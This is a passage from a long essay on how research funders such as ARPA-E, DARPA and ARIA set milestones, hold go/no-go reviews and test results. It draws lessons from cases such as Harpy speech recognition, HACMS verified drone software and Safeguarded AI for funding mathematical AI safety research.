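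In 2010, for example, ARPA-E opened a programme on batteries for electric cars. The target was a battery system that cost at most $250 per kilowatt-hour, when lithium-ion systems typically cost $800 to $1,200. The programme also set targets for how much energy the system should hold for its weight and volume. ARPA-E gave ten teams a total of $35 million. The reason for the cost target was easy to see, because cheaper batteries would let more people buy electric cars.

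George Heilmeier, who ran DARPA from 1975 to 1977, wrote eight questions for anyone proposing a project. DARPA's *The Heilmeier Catechism* lists them, in substance, as follows:

1. What do you want to achieve, in plain words?
2. How do people do this now, and where do they fall short?
3. What is new in your approach, and why should it work?
4. Who would benefit, and how much would it matter?
5. What could go wrong?
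6. What will the project cost?
7. How much time does it need?
8. **What are the mid-term and final "exams" to check for success?**

A team answers the eighth question by proposing milestones. In the invented logical induction grant, the mid-term exam is the proof due by month 18, and the final exam is a method whose error falls below the stated bound. Both exams test the answer to question 3 but not the answer to question 4, so the foundation would need a separate exam for that. It could ask engineers who build AI systems to write down, before the work starts, what they would do with the method.

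Once the programme opens, teams submit short concept papers, and ARPA-E invites some of them to submit full proposals. By the end of 2015 it had selected about 5% of applicants. Outside experts score the proposals, but the manager does not have to follow the scores. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, found that about half of ARPA-E's projects would not have been funded if the agency had simply chosen the proposals with the highest scores. Managers preferred proposals that divided the reviewers, most strongly when at least one reviewer championed the idea. Open Philanthropy similarly renewed MIRI's grant largely because of one enthusiastic reader, but it published no conditions for the renewal, whereas an ARPA-E manager agrees milestones with the team before work begins.

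The team then reports to the manager and meets with them every quarter. If the team has missed a milestone, it and the manager try to work out why, and the manager may lower the target, allow more time or drop the milestone. If the team has met its milestones easily, the manager may make the later ones harder. This keeps the work ambitious, but the prospect of harder targets gives the team a reason to hide some of its progress. The manager could avoid this by rewarding an early pass with more time, as the funder does in Wolf's model.

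### Tether's go/no-go policy

DARPA managed projects more loosely in the 1960s and 1990s, when its managers often announced a broad area of interest and funded people they thought were right for it. Heilmeier put more weight on milestones and go/no-go reviews, and so did Tony Tether, who became director in 2001. Under Tether, more projects had dated go/no-go milestones, and DARPA ended projects that missed them. According to Azoulay and colleagues, the share of its funding going to academic researchers fell by half during this period, while its total funding stayed constant.

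Many academic computer scientists objected. According to a study quoted by the Computing Research Association (CRA), which represents university departments and laboratories, DARPA's withdrawal had left a "vacuum" in which no part of the government could lead, especially in revolutionary research. In May 2005 the House Science Committee (2005) held a hearing on the apparent shift of federal support for computer science away from basic research.

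Tether testified that DARPA's spending on computer science had risen slightly since 2001, to $583 million in 2004. He said he saw a lot of hand-wringing, "but I never get an answer to the question of what we're not doing", according to CRA's *The Future of Computer Science Research in the U.S., Part 1a* (2005). A press report said he had challenged two witnesses to name important projects DARPA had refused, and neither had immediately named any. CRA's *Chronicle of Higher Ed Article on Computer Science Hearing, and Some Thoughts* (2005) disputed that account. The committee's chairman, Sherwood Boehlert, took up Tether's challenge and offered the committee as an honest broker between the two sides.

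Tether had a point, since people who say that a funder neglects important work should be able to name some of it. But a list of refused projects would leave out projects that professors never proposed because they could not produce a result before the first go/no-go date. DARPA would have no record of these. A funder could look for them by asking researchers in confidence what they would propose if the first review came two years later.

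The fall in the academic share does not prove that the milestones drove university researchers away, because Tether also moved DARPA towards closing the gap between discoveries and military use, and companies would probably have won more of that work under any system of review. The complaint is more convincing when applied to both changes together, since a funder that wants usable results soon and ends projects that don't deliver them on time will probably end up with fewer people working on long-term questions.

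### What ARPA-E did when projects fell behind

Goldstein and Kearney analysed ARPA-E's records up to the end of 2015 as consultants to a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. Their figures appear in the committee's report, *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017). Managers rated each project every quarter as green if it was on track, yellow if it had missed milestones but could recover, and red if it had missed major "go/no-go" milestones and might not recover. Overall, 55% of the quarterly ratings were green, 38% were yellow and 7% were red.

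| Rating this quarter | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

About a third of red ratings therefore improved by the next quarter. The table has no column for projects that ended, so it somewhat overstates a red project's chance of recovery. Even so, some projects rated red for several quarters in a row ran to their full term.

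ARPA-E ended 25 of the 440 projects in this part of the analysis early, or about 6%. The National Academies describe all 440 as completed, but elsewhere they count 234 completed projects and 471 started ones, so the true share could be between 5% and 11%. If missing a go/no-go milestone had automatically ended a project, ARPA-E would have stopped roughly four projects in ten, because 39% were rated red in at least one quarter. Even on the highest estimate, it ended only about one in four of the projects that were ever rated red. ARPA-E's go/no-go milestones therefore mostly prompted a decision by the manager instead of ending projects automatically.

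Managers were more likely to expand projects than to cut them. The average project gained half a year and $0.2 million, on an initial award of about $2.3 million. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or deleted. The real figure is probably higher, because staff sometimes changed a target without recording it as a new milestone. ARPA-E also kept no systematic record of why managers made these changes. A foundation that lets its milestones change should keep the original wording and the reason for each change, so that it can later tell whether a team found a better target or missed the first one.

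Whether this leniency is wise depends on how well the manager can tell a team with a temporary problem from one with a bad idea. In the stopping example, missing the 70/30 milestone at year 2 lowered the foundation's probability that the agenda was sound to about 0.06, below the 0.10 it needed to continue. A manager who knows the work could give some of the teams that miss the milestone a second chance, but this makes sense only if the manager is at least 1.7 times as likely to give it to a sound team as to an unsound one. If the manager is twice as likely, the second chance justifies about seven more months of funding, and if four times as likely, about 3.4 years. We can't tell from ARPA-E's records how well its managers made this distinction, because nobody knows which of the projects they ended would have succeeded.

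Close contact may itself be a reason for patience. *Optimal Project Management* (2026) models a team that works towards a target and suffers random setbacks. The funder should abandon the project once it has fallen far enough behind. Under the best contract, the funder does this sooner than it would if it didn't need incentives to keep the team working. A manager who talks to a team every few weeks is closer to not needing those incentives, and so can tolerate more setbacks than a foundation that reads one report a year.

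Managers at ARPA-E also leave before many of their projects end. Seventy per cent of projects changed manager at least once, but Goldstein and Kearney found no significant relationship between these changes and early termination or a project's final rating. Written milestones may have helped new managers take over, who could see from them what the team had promised. Azoulay and colleagues point out that managers who serve short terms have little reason to make safe choices, but also may not suffer if the programme fails.

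A milestone can become useless if the agreement takes too long to sign. The *Retrospective on the Design and Implementation of the Milestone-Based Fusion Development Program* (2026) describes a separate Energy Department programme in which many fusion companies had met, or nearly met, many of their early milestones by the time they signed their agreements with the department. The department could learn little from those milestones about whether the companies would meet the harder ones. If the foundation and the two mathematicians spend nine months negotiating their grant, they should check before signing that the month-18 proof is still an open problem.

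An ARPA-E team can also lose its funding for reasons unrelated to its milestones. According to CATF's *Continued uncertainty* (2026), two Energy Department cancellation lists from October 2025 covered 648 awards, and the department's April 2026 list of awards to retain or modify covered only 284 of them. Some of the awards on the April list were from ARPA-E. A manager can keep a promise to a team only while the institution above the manager supports it, and the same is true of a programme officer at a foundation whose donor may lose interest in AI safety.

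### Did ARPA-E cut the right projects?

Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold 'em*, studied how managers used their power to expand, shorten or abandon projects. Managers often made changes, especially to timelines, and responded more to poor performance than to strong. Projects that had time or money cut were less likely to produce short-term research outputs than projects that ended up a similar size without a cut. Goldstein and Kearney concluded that active management reduces risk across a set of projects and, combined with a willingness to take risks at the start, can make mission-oriented funding more productive.

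A manager who is good at spotting failing projects would produce this pattern, but so would one who ended projects at random. Suppose ARPA-E plans some projects for two years and others for three, all equally good, and every team publishes one paper in its last six months. The agency then ends some of the three-year projects after two years, choosing them by lot. The cut projects look much worse than the two-year projects because they end before their teams publish anything. A real three-year team may also have nothing to publish after two years if it has spent them building equipment or, in mathematics, working out definitions.

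The ratings are also weaker evidence than they seem that ARPA-E cut projects for poor performance, because the same manager rates a project and recommends ending it. All but three of the projects that ARPA-E ended early had a red rating in their final quarter, but a manager who had already decided to end a project would presumably rate it red. Ratings by someone with no say in the project's funding would be better evidence.

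The agency could test whether it is ending the right projects by asking managers to name the ones they are unsure about, continuing half of those at random, and comparing the results. This would work reasonably well for papers and patents but badly for breakthroughs. If ARPA-E had continued 12 of the 25 projects it ended, and each had a 10% chance of a major success, there would still be a 28% chance that none of them would have one.

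The same problem applies to whole technologies. *Should We Give Up After Solyndra?* (Webster, Fisher-Vanden et al., 2015) models how a funder should divide money between energy technologies when research outcomes are uncertain. Solyndra was a solar company that went bankrupt after receiving a large federal loan guarantee. In the paper's case study of wind and solar power, poor early results did not necessarily mean that the funder should stop investing.

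### When successes are one in a thousand

Azoulay and colleagues argue that an agency's success at finding one-in-a-thousand ideas can't be measured before politicians decide its future, so its overall record may not help it defend its cuts. ARPA-E had started 471 projects by the end of 2015. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of transforming the energy industry, there was a 62% chance that none would. Even if better managers had doubled those odds, the chance of no success would have been 39%. Six years of projects therefore could not have shown whether the managers were good at finding such ideas, even if every result had been known as soon as the project ended.

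Evaluators usually count papers, patents and new investment instead, which can mislead them. Physics Today's *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone* reports a study by Goldstein and others of start-ups that ARPA-E funded. After their awards, the start-ups obtained patents at twice the rate of comparable companies, but 10 to 15 years after their founding they had done no better in business. An evaluator who judged ARPA-E by these patents would have expected more commercial success than the start-ups achieved. The patents may still prove valuable to others, and start-ups are only some of the teams ARPA-E funds.

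A theory funder has the same problem with lemmas and papers, and has far fewer projects. So it should judge its exit decisions partly by whether the evidence at the time supported them. It could show reviewers who don't know the outcomes the evidence available at the time of each decision, mixed with evidence from grants that continued. The reviewers would then say which grants they would have ended. If they often disagree with the funder, the funder either used information it didn't record or made poor decisions.

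### Does agent foundations fit the model?

Azoulay and colleagues set three conditions for using the ARPA model. The mission must have measurable goals and sub-goals. The technology must already exist but be relatively unexplored, with a lot of room to improve. And something must be preventing private companies from turning good ideas into things people use.

The mission of agent foundations is to make advanced AI safe, and some of its sub-goals are measurable. The foundation in the invented grant can state an error bound and check whether a method meets it. But nobody can say how much a bound twice as good would reduce the danger from AI, whereas ARPA-E could estimate how many more people would buy an electric car if its battery cost half as much. Other parts of the field, such as MIRI's work on deconfusion, don't have even a measurable sub-goal. The American BRAIN Initiative, which aims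 to revolutionise our understanding of the human brain, has the same difficulty. Azoulay and colleagues think the ARPA model may not suit it because there is no practical way to measure how well scientists understand the brain.

Most of agent foundations is at too early a stage to meet the second condition. Engineers grade a technology's maturity on a nine-point scale, from basic principles at level 1 to a system in regular use at level 9. *People, Places & Things* (2026) reports, based on conversations with ARPA-E managers, that agencies like ARPA-E often work at about levels 3 to 6, which run roughly from a first proof that the concept works to a prototype in realistic conditions. ARPA-E tells applicants that their work "may be high risk, but must be feasible". Before 2016 nobody knew whether any computable method could do what logical induction does, so a manager could not have asked for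 proof that it was feasible. Now that an algorithm exists, a programme to make it faster would come closer to meeting this condition.

The third condition is the easiest to meet. A company that pays for a theorem about safe AI cannot stop its competitors from using it, so companies will tend to fund too little of this work. But an ARPA-type manager usually helps a technology overcome a particular obstacle, such as the cost of a demonstration plant. Published mathematics costs almost nothing to copy. The main obstacle to using it is that its authors don't know how anyone would apply it in a real system, and introducing them to companies will help only if someone can first explain what those companies could use.

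How soon a funder should end a project also depends on how easily it can replace it. A manager with ten battery teams can end one project and give the money to a rival approach the next month. In a version of the model in *Optimal Project Management*, the funder can pay a fixed cost to replace a failing approach with a fresh one, and should do so once progress falls below a certain level. A foundation that supports a single theory team would have to find new mathematicians and wait for them to learn the subject. It should therefore accept more delay than an ARPA-E manager would, unless it has better uses for the money outside the field.

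Agent foundations as a whole does not meet the conditions, although a narrow programme on fast approximations to logical induction, with several competing teams, might. But the conditions are Azoulay and colleagues' judgment, based mainly on two agencies, and DARPA's own history suggests a looser version of the model. In the 1960s its managers had great freedom and held few go/no-go reviews, though researchers still had to report every quarter. One of those managers, Robert Taylor, put together the team that built the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. A foundation could similarly hire someone who understands the mathematics and give that person the authority to move or end funding. It could require a conversation every three months without making continued funding depend on a proof by month 18.

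## Two DARPA programmes with fixed targets: speech understanding and verified software

ARPA-E's records show how managers treated projects that fell behind, but not whether the projects had the right targets. Two DARPA programmes help us judge targets, because the agency fixed a test early in each and we can compare the results with what DARPA wanted. It funded research on computers that could understand speech from 1971 to 1976, and on vehicle software that could resist hackers from 2012 to 2017. The best teams did well on both tests. DARPA turned down a follow-on to the speech programme but applied the software methods to other military systems.

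### A thousand words and ten per cent error

In 1971 almost nobody had experience with machines that could follow connected speech, in which words run together without pauses. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, DARPA (then called ARPA) set up a study group that year to encourage such work and set goals for it. Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon University chaired it. KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program* lists most of the goals for the resulting programme, Speech Understanding Research. By 1976 a system should handle about 1,000 words from cooperative speakers in a quiet room, using an artificial grammar, with less than 10% semantic error.

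A semantic error meant that the machine had misinterpreted the request. Recognising "the" as "a" did not count if the machine still retrieved the right document. The group also allowed about 300 million computer instructions for each second of speech. The teams' machines were hundreds of times too slow to do this in real time, but the group expected faster ones.

The best performer was Harpy, which Bruce Lowerre built at Carnegie Mellon in a group led by Raj Reddy.

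| | Target set in 1971 | Harpy in 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | About 1,000 words | 1,011 words |
| Speakers | Many | Five |
| Setting | Quiet room, good microphone | Computer terminal room, close-talking microphone |
| Tuning to each speaker | Slight | 20 to 30 training sentences |
| Task | Constrained, with an artificial grammar | Requests for documents, with about 33 possible words at each point |
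| Semantic error | Below 10% | 5% |
| Instructions per second of speech | About 300 million | About 28 million |

Before anyone spoke to Harpy, a program combined the grammar with the pronunciation of every word into a single network of about 15,000 states. Each path through the network was a permitted sentence, and each state had an expected sound. As someone spoke, Harpy compared short stretches of the recording with these sounds and gave each path a score. It kept only the paths that scored close to the best one, a method now known as beam search, then chose the best one at the end. Dropping weak paths early saved a great deal of computing, but Harpy could lose the right sentence if the speaker slurred the first word.

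On the computer Lowerre used, Harpy took about 80 times as long as the speech, or four minutes for a three-second request. It still met the speed target, because the study group had set the limit in computer instructions rather than minutes. This was sensible, since a limit in minutes would have tested the computers of 1976, which the teams could not improve.

Harpy misunderstood about nine of its 184 test sentences. If these were a fair sample, its true error rate was probably between 2% and 9%, so it probably didn't pass by luck. But the test used only five speakers, so it could not show how well Harpy would understand someone with an unusual voice.

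### Had Harpy met the target?

Dennis Klatt, a speech scientist at MIT, reviewed the finished systems in 1977 and judged that Harpy had met the programme's goals. Its builders thought so too. But DARPA did not fund the five-year follow-on that researchers had hoped for. According to Daniel Crevier's 1993 history of AI, DARPA believed researchers had promised a system that could respond to a pilot's spoken commands, and felt cheated when it got one that understood words only in particular orders.

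Much of the disagreement is about the grammar. The study group had asked for an artificial grammar but had not said how restrictive it could be. Harpy's grammar allowed about 33 words at each point in a sentence. HWIM, a rival system from the company Bolt Beranek and Newman, answered questions about travel budgets, and its grammar allowed about 195. It understood only 44% of its test sentences. For five-word sentences, HWIM's grammar allowed roughly 7,000 times as many possibilities as Harpy's, so the scores alone can't show which system was better at recognising speech.

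Klatt and Crevier can both be right, because the target described something different from what the agency wanted. Turn, Hoffman and Lippiatt, of the RAND Corporation, studied for DARPA which military uses of speech recognition would be attractive in practice. The target assumed a cooperative speaker in a quiet room, but a pilot speaks in a noisy cockpit, may be frightened and has not memorised a grammar. The study group probably had good reasons to start with the easier case, but a system could meet the target without giving much evidence about how it would perform in a cockpit.

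The people judging the programme had also changed. Heilmeier became director four years after the group set its goals, and he wanted research to have a clear military use. The goals specified what a system should do by 1976, but not what the agency would fund if one succeeded. Exit criteria usually cover failure, but this case suggests that a funder should also state in writing what it will fund if a project succeeds. Otherwise a team can meet its goals and still lose its funding because a new official wants something else.

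### Work fitted to the target

When funding depends on a test, a team has a reason to do whatever passes it, even if the result is less useful. Suppose a team can build a narrow system with an 80% chance of passing or a flexible one with a 40% chance, and the funder values a flexible success three times as highly. The flexible system has a higher expected value for the funder (1.2 versus 0.8), but if the team will lose its funding after a failure, it will build the narrow one.

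Harpy looks like an example of this, since its designers compiled every permitted sentence in advance, which they couldn't have done for ordinary English. Yet it was also one of the programme's most influential systems. Its search method, beam search, became a standard part of speech recognisers. In the 1980s, after DARPA had returned to the subject, Carnegie Mellon's Sphinx system combined beam search with statistical models that learned from recordings. Harpy's restrictive grammar was specific to the test, but an official who dismissed the whole system as a trick in 1976 would have missed the wider usefulness of its search method.

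The target also helped Harpy by leaving the method open. Newell's group had recommended using knowledge at six levels, from raw sound to meaning. Carnegie Mellon's other main system, Hearsay-II, followed this idea closely. Its separate modules posted their guesses on a shared "blackboard" and corrected each other. Harpy instead put nearly everything into one network, and it made fewer errors. If the agency had set milestones for six working modules, Harpy would have failed them and Hearsay-II might have passed. A funder that is unsure which approach is best should therefore specify the result and let the team choose the method.

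Even so, the final test did not measure whether a system's ideas might be useful elsewhere. Other AI researchers used Hearsay-II's blackboard architecture for other problems, such as interpreting sonar signals, and a funder that looked only at error rates would have missed that.

The agency could have learned more from a second, surprise test. After Harpy passed, an outsider could have chosen a new subject and a looser grammar, given the team two months to adapt, and measured the error again. A small increase in error would have suggested that the method was general. The foundation in the invented logical induction grant could similarly keep one class of statements off the list it shows the team. Once the team has a proof for a listed class, the foundation would ask how much of the argument also applies to the hidden class.

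### Proving that software works

In 1975 ARPA's headquarters was unwilling to spend much on John McCarthy's research into formal reasoning at Stanford, because it thought work on understanding mathematical proofs had little bearing on defence. In 2012 DARPA opened a programme that depended on such proofs, High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), which aimed to protect vehicles from hackers by proving that important parts of their software behaved correctly.

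Suppose a drone has room in its memory for a message of 100 characters. If someone sends 120 and the software doesn't check the length, the extra characters may overwrite other instructions, and an attacker can use this to take control. A tester can try messages of many lengths and may still miss the one that causes trouble. In formal verification, engineers write down exactly what the software must never do, such as store anything outside the space reserved for the message, and then prove from the code that this holds for every possible message. A computer checks each step of the proof.

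The proof covers only what the engineers wrote down, under the assumptions they made. At the launch, DARPA's *High Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS)* (2012) explained that the proof was to show that a program did its job, obeyed its safety and security rules and stayed within its resources, provided that the hardware and surroundings matched their descriptions.

The mathematics had been ready for some years. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) write in *The HACMS program* that two existing pieces of verified software were crucial to the decision to fund the work. One was seL4, an operating system core that can keep programs on the same computer strictly apart. The other was CompCert, which translates code written by people into machine instructions without changing its meaning. Automatic tools had also improved: the best program of 2002 for solving a standard kind of logical puzzle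 needed about 1,000 seconds for 80 test problems, while the best of 2011 needed 40 seconds on the same computer.

Verification was still laborious. The seL4 team spent two person-years designing and writing about 10,000 lines of code, and 11 more proving them correct. At that rate, a full proof of the 80,000 lines that HACMS researchers produced for their first vehicle would have taken about 88 person-years. Instead, the researchers relied heavily on Ivory, a new programming language that automatically rules out many common errors, and kept the most demanding proofs for the most important parts.

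### The attack tests

Kathleen Fisher, the founding programme manager, divided HACMS into three 18-month phases. Researchers first tried their methods on a hobbyist's quadcopter that everyone could study. Boeing's engineers then applied them to the Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself or carry pilots. Other teams worked on ground vehicles.

A Red Team of professional hackers, led by the non-profit engineering company Draper Laboratory, attacked the vehicles at the start and after each phase. The security firm Assured Information Security did most of the hacking. The attackers had six weeks for each of the main tests. They also had the source code and all the design documents, which a real enemy would seldom have.

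| Stage | What the attackers tried | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Start | To break into the original vehicles | They found serious weaknesses in every vehicle |
| End of phase 1 | To break into the rebuilt quadcopter by radio | They failed |
| End of phase 2 | To break into the quadcopter and the helicopter by radio, then to spread from a part of the onboard computer they already controlled | They failed at both |
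| Phase 3 | To disrupt the helicopter from an infected USB device and from tampered camera software | Both attacks failed |

At the start, the attackers crashed the quadcopter operator's computer and then took over the quadcopter in flight. They compromised the helicopter in less than an hour, according to *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018).

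By the end of phase 1, the team had proved that the quadcopter would discard any message that lacked the right credentials or format, and would eventually act on any proper message that reached it. Researchers had restored almost all of its original functions, including about 80% of its ability to follow a route by satellite navigation. The Red Team checked functions as well as security, so the team could not meet the target with a secure but useless drone that ignored every message.

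The phase 2 test was much harder. Fisher and colleagues explain that the researchers had added an ordinary, unverified camera program to the quadcopter, since few real vehicles can have all their software replaced. The attackers received full control of the section of the computer that ran this program. They destroyed the camera program during flight, but seL4 kept them from reaching anything else, and the quadcopter kept flying normally. The helicopter's flight tests happened 18 months ahead of schedule. DARPA's *HACMS* reports that the attackers also tried to escape from their section while the helicopter was flying with two test pilots aboard, and failed again.

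### Flaws outside the proofs

DARPA adds that nobody has yet hacked the system, though people tried at the DEF CON hacking conference. But the Red Team's final report, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), praises an "unprecedented level of security" against many important kinds of attack while reporting that weaknesses remained.

Some of these weaknesses came from the specifications. One aircraft could leave the area its software should have kept it in, because the written rule didn't fully capture what its designers wanted. The attackers could make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles because its designers had modelled its braking badly. Other weaknesses were in communications, which HACMS had largely excluded from its scope early on. Some non-experts misunderstood what a tool guaranteed, and so built systems that were less secure than they believed.

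Cofer and colleagues write that the Red Team found no exploitable weakness in the parts of the aircraft that researchers had rebuilt. They also quote its conclusion that the verified components it assessed in the last phase had no memory errors, arithmetic faults or failures of isolation. These findings are compatible with Draper's list if the components met their specifications but the specifications were sometimes wrong. A theorem in safety theory can likewise be correct but describe the wrong property.

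HACMS had a way to find mistakes in its specifications, because the attackers could drive the finished vehicle into an obstacle without knowing which specification was wrong or understanding the proofs.

### Why the attacks were a good test

Attackers, rather than the researchers who built the software, judged whether it was secure. They had a strong incentive to find a flaw, and a successful break-in would have been hard to dispute. They were not entirely independent, since DARPA also paid them and they met regularly with the builders to share their findings. These meetings helped the builders fix problems between phases, but by the last phase they had also given the builders some idea of how these attackers worked. A new group, such as the one at DEF CON, was therefore a useful extra check.

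The first round of attacks made the later ones more informative. The Red Team had already found serious weaknesses in all the original vehicles, so its failure against the finished ones was less likely to reflect a lack of skill. Suppose it would get into a badly protected vehicle nine times in ten and a well-protected one once in ten. Its failure would then multiply the odds that a vehicle is well protected by nine. In the stopping example, passing the 70/30 milestone multiplied the odds that an agenda was sound by only 2.3.

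A theory funder could test its reviewers in a similar way. Before showing them a new agenda, it could give them two or three old ones, with the names removed, that other researchers later showed to be flawed. If the reviewers find nothing wrong with those, their approval of the new agenda is weak evidence that it is sound. In a small field the reviewers may recognise the old work, so the funder might have to ask a mathematician to write a plausible agenda with a hidden flaw.

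HACMS also had the advantage of starting after seL4 and CompCert existed, so DARPA could have learned something from a failed test about whether engineers could apply known methods to a whole vehicle. If DARPA had set the same test in the 1970s, the attackers would have broken in every time, and it might have concluded that the mathematics was worthless when it was only unfinished. Agent foundations today resembles formal verification before seL4 more than after it. ARIA later cited HACMS in support of its Safeguarded AI programme, and the comparison is strongest where that programme also uses proof tools that already work.

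Fisher and colleagues explain what the researchers had to deliver after each phase, but not what DARPA would have done if the attackers had won, so it would be too strong to call the attacks go/no-go milestones. The successes did affect DARPA's plans. After the first two phases, it began working with military partners to use the methods elsewhere, and it later applied them to satellites and self-driving trucks.

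### AI Quantified

In 2024 DARPA opened AI Quantified (AIQ), a programme closer to safety theory that looks for mathematical guarantees about what AI systems can do. In DARPA (2024), the programme's manager, Patrick Shafto, objects that people now evaluate AI with quizzes like those they give each other. A chatbot that answers a question correctly may fail when somebody rewords the question, so a good score gives little assurance about real use. He wants guarantees about generalisation, meaning how a system will perform on untested cases, and argues that only mathematics can supply them.

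DARPA's *AIQ Artificial Intelligence Quantified* presents the programme as a test of the hypothesis that mathematical foundations, together with better measurement and modelling, can guarantee an AI system's capabilities and explain when and why they will appear. DARPA could therefore learn something useful even if the programme fails, provided the teams explain which part of the hypothesis was wrong.

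The work has two phases and ends with an evaluation meeting, according to HigherGov's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2024). GrantExec's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* lists three levels of capability: specific problems, classes of problems and natural classes of problems. A specific problem might be one sum, a class all sums of two three-digit numbers, and a natural class the arithmetic an accountant does at work. The theory teams must address at least one level. In *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)*, DARPA asks them to derive mathematical results about generalisation, check them by experiment and write software that demonstrates them. Applicants also had to argue that their approach was likely to meet the programme's metrics and milestones.

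In December 2025 the software company Kitware announced a $3.7 million contract to develop an evaluation framework and lead the testing. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) calls the framework MAGNET. The main evaluation had not yet taken place, so AIQ is useful here for its design but not yet for its results.

DARPA avoids a weakness of the invented logical induction grant by asking for experiments as well as proofs. A team could complete that grant without ever trying its method on a real system. But a team could still fit its work to DARPA's target by proving a guarantee for a class of problems too narrow to matter, a criticism also made of Harpy's grammar. Or it might prove a guarantee too weak to be useful, such as that a system will answer at least 20% of questions correctly when in practice it answers 90%.

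An evaluator could guard against both by asking for predictions. Suppose a model answers 92% of a set of questions correctly. The evaluator describes a wider set, including reworded versions, but keeps the questions secret. The theorists then use their mathematics to predict the model's score on the wider set. A correct prediction of 70% to 75% is good evidence for the theory, while a range of 10% to 100% is no evidence. The evaluator would need to repeat this many times, because a team might get one narrow prediction right by luck.

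### How close the tests came to the real aim

The HACMS tests came closer than the speech target to measuring what DARPA wanted. DARPA feared that hackers would take over military vehicles, so it hired hackers to try, on real vehicles and eventually in flight. The main gaps were the kinds of attack DARPA had excluded, including many attacks on communications. The speech target measured a real ability, but under conditions that a military user would rarely meet, and it didn't test how easily the system could move to a new task.

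AIQ is probably somewhere between them. Generalisation is clearly relevant to whether someone should rely on an AI system, but a soldier or an intelligence analyst may face an opponent who looks for inputs that make the system fail. A guarantee about average performance on a natural class of problems would be weak protection against such an opponent. Guaranteeing performance on every input in the class would give strong protection, but it would be much harder to prove.

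A funder of agent foundations can't rehearse the arrival of AI far more capable than people, as DARPA could rehearse a hacking attack, so any test it sets now will be a substitute. In the invented grant, the foundation could pay an outside mathematician to spend six weeks looking for statements on which the team's finished method has a larger error than promised. If the proof is right and its assumptions hold, the search will find none. One counterexample would reveal a mistake in the proof, the assumptions or the code, but even a thorough search that found nothing wouldn't show whether the method would make any AI system safer.

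## ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme and its cancelled £18m award

DARPA's AI Quantified programme is paying for mathematics that predicts how well an AI system will perform. In 2024 Britain's ARIA began a more ambitious programme, Safeguarded AI. It aimed to produce proofs that an AI system would act safely in a power grid or a supply chain, develop software to check the proofs, and find customers who would rely on them. The programme has £59 million and is due to finish at the end of 2027. In 2025 ARIA cancelled an £18 million award from this budget before any team had received the money or missed a milestone. The programme's director had come to expect that AI companies would soon produce much of what the award was meant to buy.

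### The gatekeeper

David Dalrymple, a software engineer, designed the programme and was its first director. Like Soares and Fallenstein, he thought that tests alone could not show an AI system to be safe (Dalrymple, *Safeguarded AI*, 2024). He wanted a guarantee that covers every situation within a stated range, like an engineer's calculation that a bridge will hold any load up to 40 tonnes.

His solution was a gatekeeper, an AI system that lets another AI act only when a checkable proof shows that the action meets a safety specification. Suppose an AI controls part of the electricity grid. Engineers, helped by AI assistants, first write a mathematical model of the grid. Where they are unsure, such as about how many electric cars will charge at once, the model allows a range of possibilities. They then write the specification, which might require the chance of a blackout in the next hour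 to stay below one in a million under every possibility in the model. Before the controller acts, another AI searches for a proof that the planned action meets this requirement, and a small, simple program checks the proof. If the check fails, a more cautious backup controller takes over.

Nobody has to trust the AI that searches for the proof, because the checker will reject an invalid proof. As with HACMS, though, a valid proof does not protect against a mistake in the model or the specification.

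Dalrymple also hoped to change what governments and companies believed was possible. He argued that they might agree to follow a safe route to advanced AI together if they thought it would take less than 15 years and would meanwhile earn more than 5% of what unrestricted AI could earn.

### Three claims to refute

Dalrymple built the programme around three claims a sceptic might make, and assigned each to a Technical Area (TA). The table uses the original TA numbers, which ARIA has since changed.

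| Technical Area | Sceptical claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| TA1, Scaffolding | Nobody can state formally what safety means in the real world | A tool with which experts who aren't mathematicians can model their own systems and write specifications for them |
| TA2, Machine Learning | Even with a specification, an AI that provably meets it could not compete economically | A trained controller for an important system, in simulation, with proven safety bounds and better results than uncertified rivals |
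| TA3, Applications | Even if such an AI existed, nobody would use it | An organisation that runs one in its real operations |

An outsider could recognise each of these refutations, which makes them better goals than "progress on safe AI". They would not work as exit criteria by themselves, because a demonstration that has failed so far could still succeed later.

In most of the programme, someone outside a team could judge whether its work was good enough. The applications teams had to find out what customers needed and eventually persuade one to use the result. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, April 2025) described two of the first nine teams. One planned to coordinate electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries to support the grid. Its engineers thought power companies had avoided the AI method the team planned to use because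 it had no safety guarantee, so the team could later ask those companies whether a guarantee had changed their minds.

The software developers were to agree a list of requirements with the theorists and then meet it. Users across the programme would review the human-interface designers, and the applications teams would set benchmarks for the machine learning. Dalrymple planned to judge the theorists largely by how much they built on one another's work, and partly by subjective review.

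ARIA funded theory first because most of the programme depended on it. ARIA had planned to open the applications area last, but moved it to second after public feedback so that people with real problems to solve could influence the tools before anyone built them. Roberts and Weitzman's model supports this order, since interviewing power engineers costs far less than building software.

### Judging theorists by who uses their work

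The theory area, TA1.1, was to define a common language in which people and AI systems could write models, specifications and proofs about anything from a radio network to an epidemic. In its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), ARIA offered up to £3.5 million for the first year and expected to make 10 to 16 awards. The theorists would jointly write one dissertation-length document defining the language. ARIA hoped that, at best, the document would matter as much as Edgar Codd's 1970 paper on relational data, which led to the standard language for querying databases.

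Applicants had to choose a problem that a good plan for the whole language might well need to solve, but they did not need to have such a plan. They had to define the problem with several criteria precise enough, in principle, for a computer proof checker to read. They also had to name earlier work and say which criteria it failed, compare two or three possible approaches, and explain how the project differed from what they would have done without ARIA. They proposed what would count as success, such as proving three stated properties of a construction, and said when they expected to settle the question if the answer was yes.

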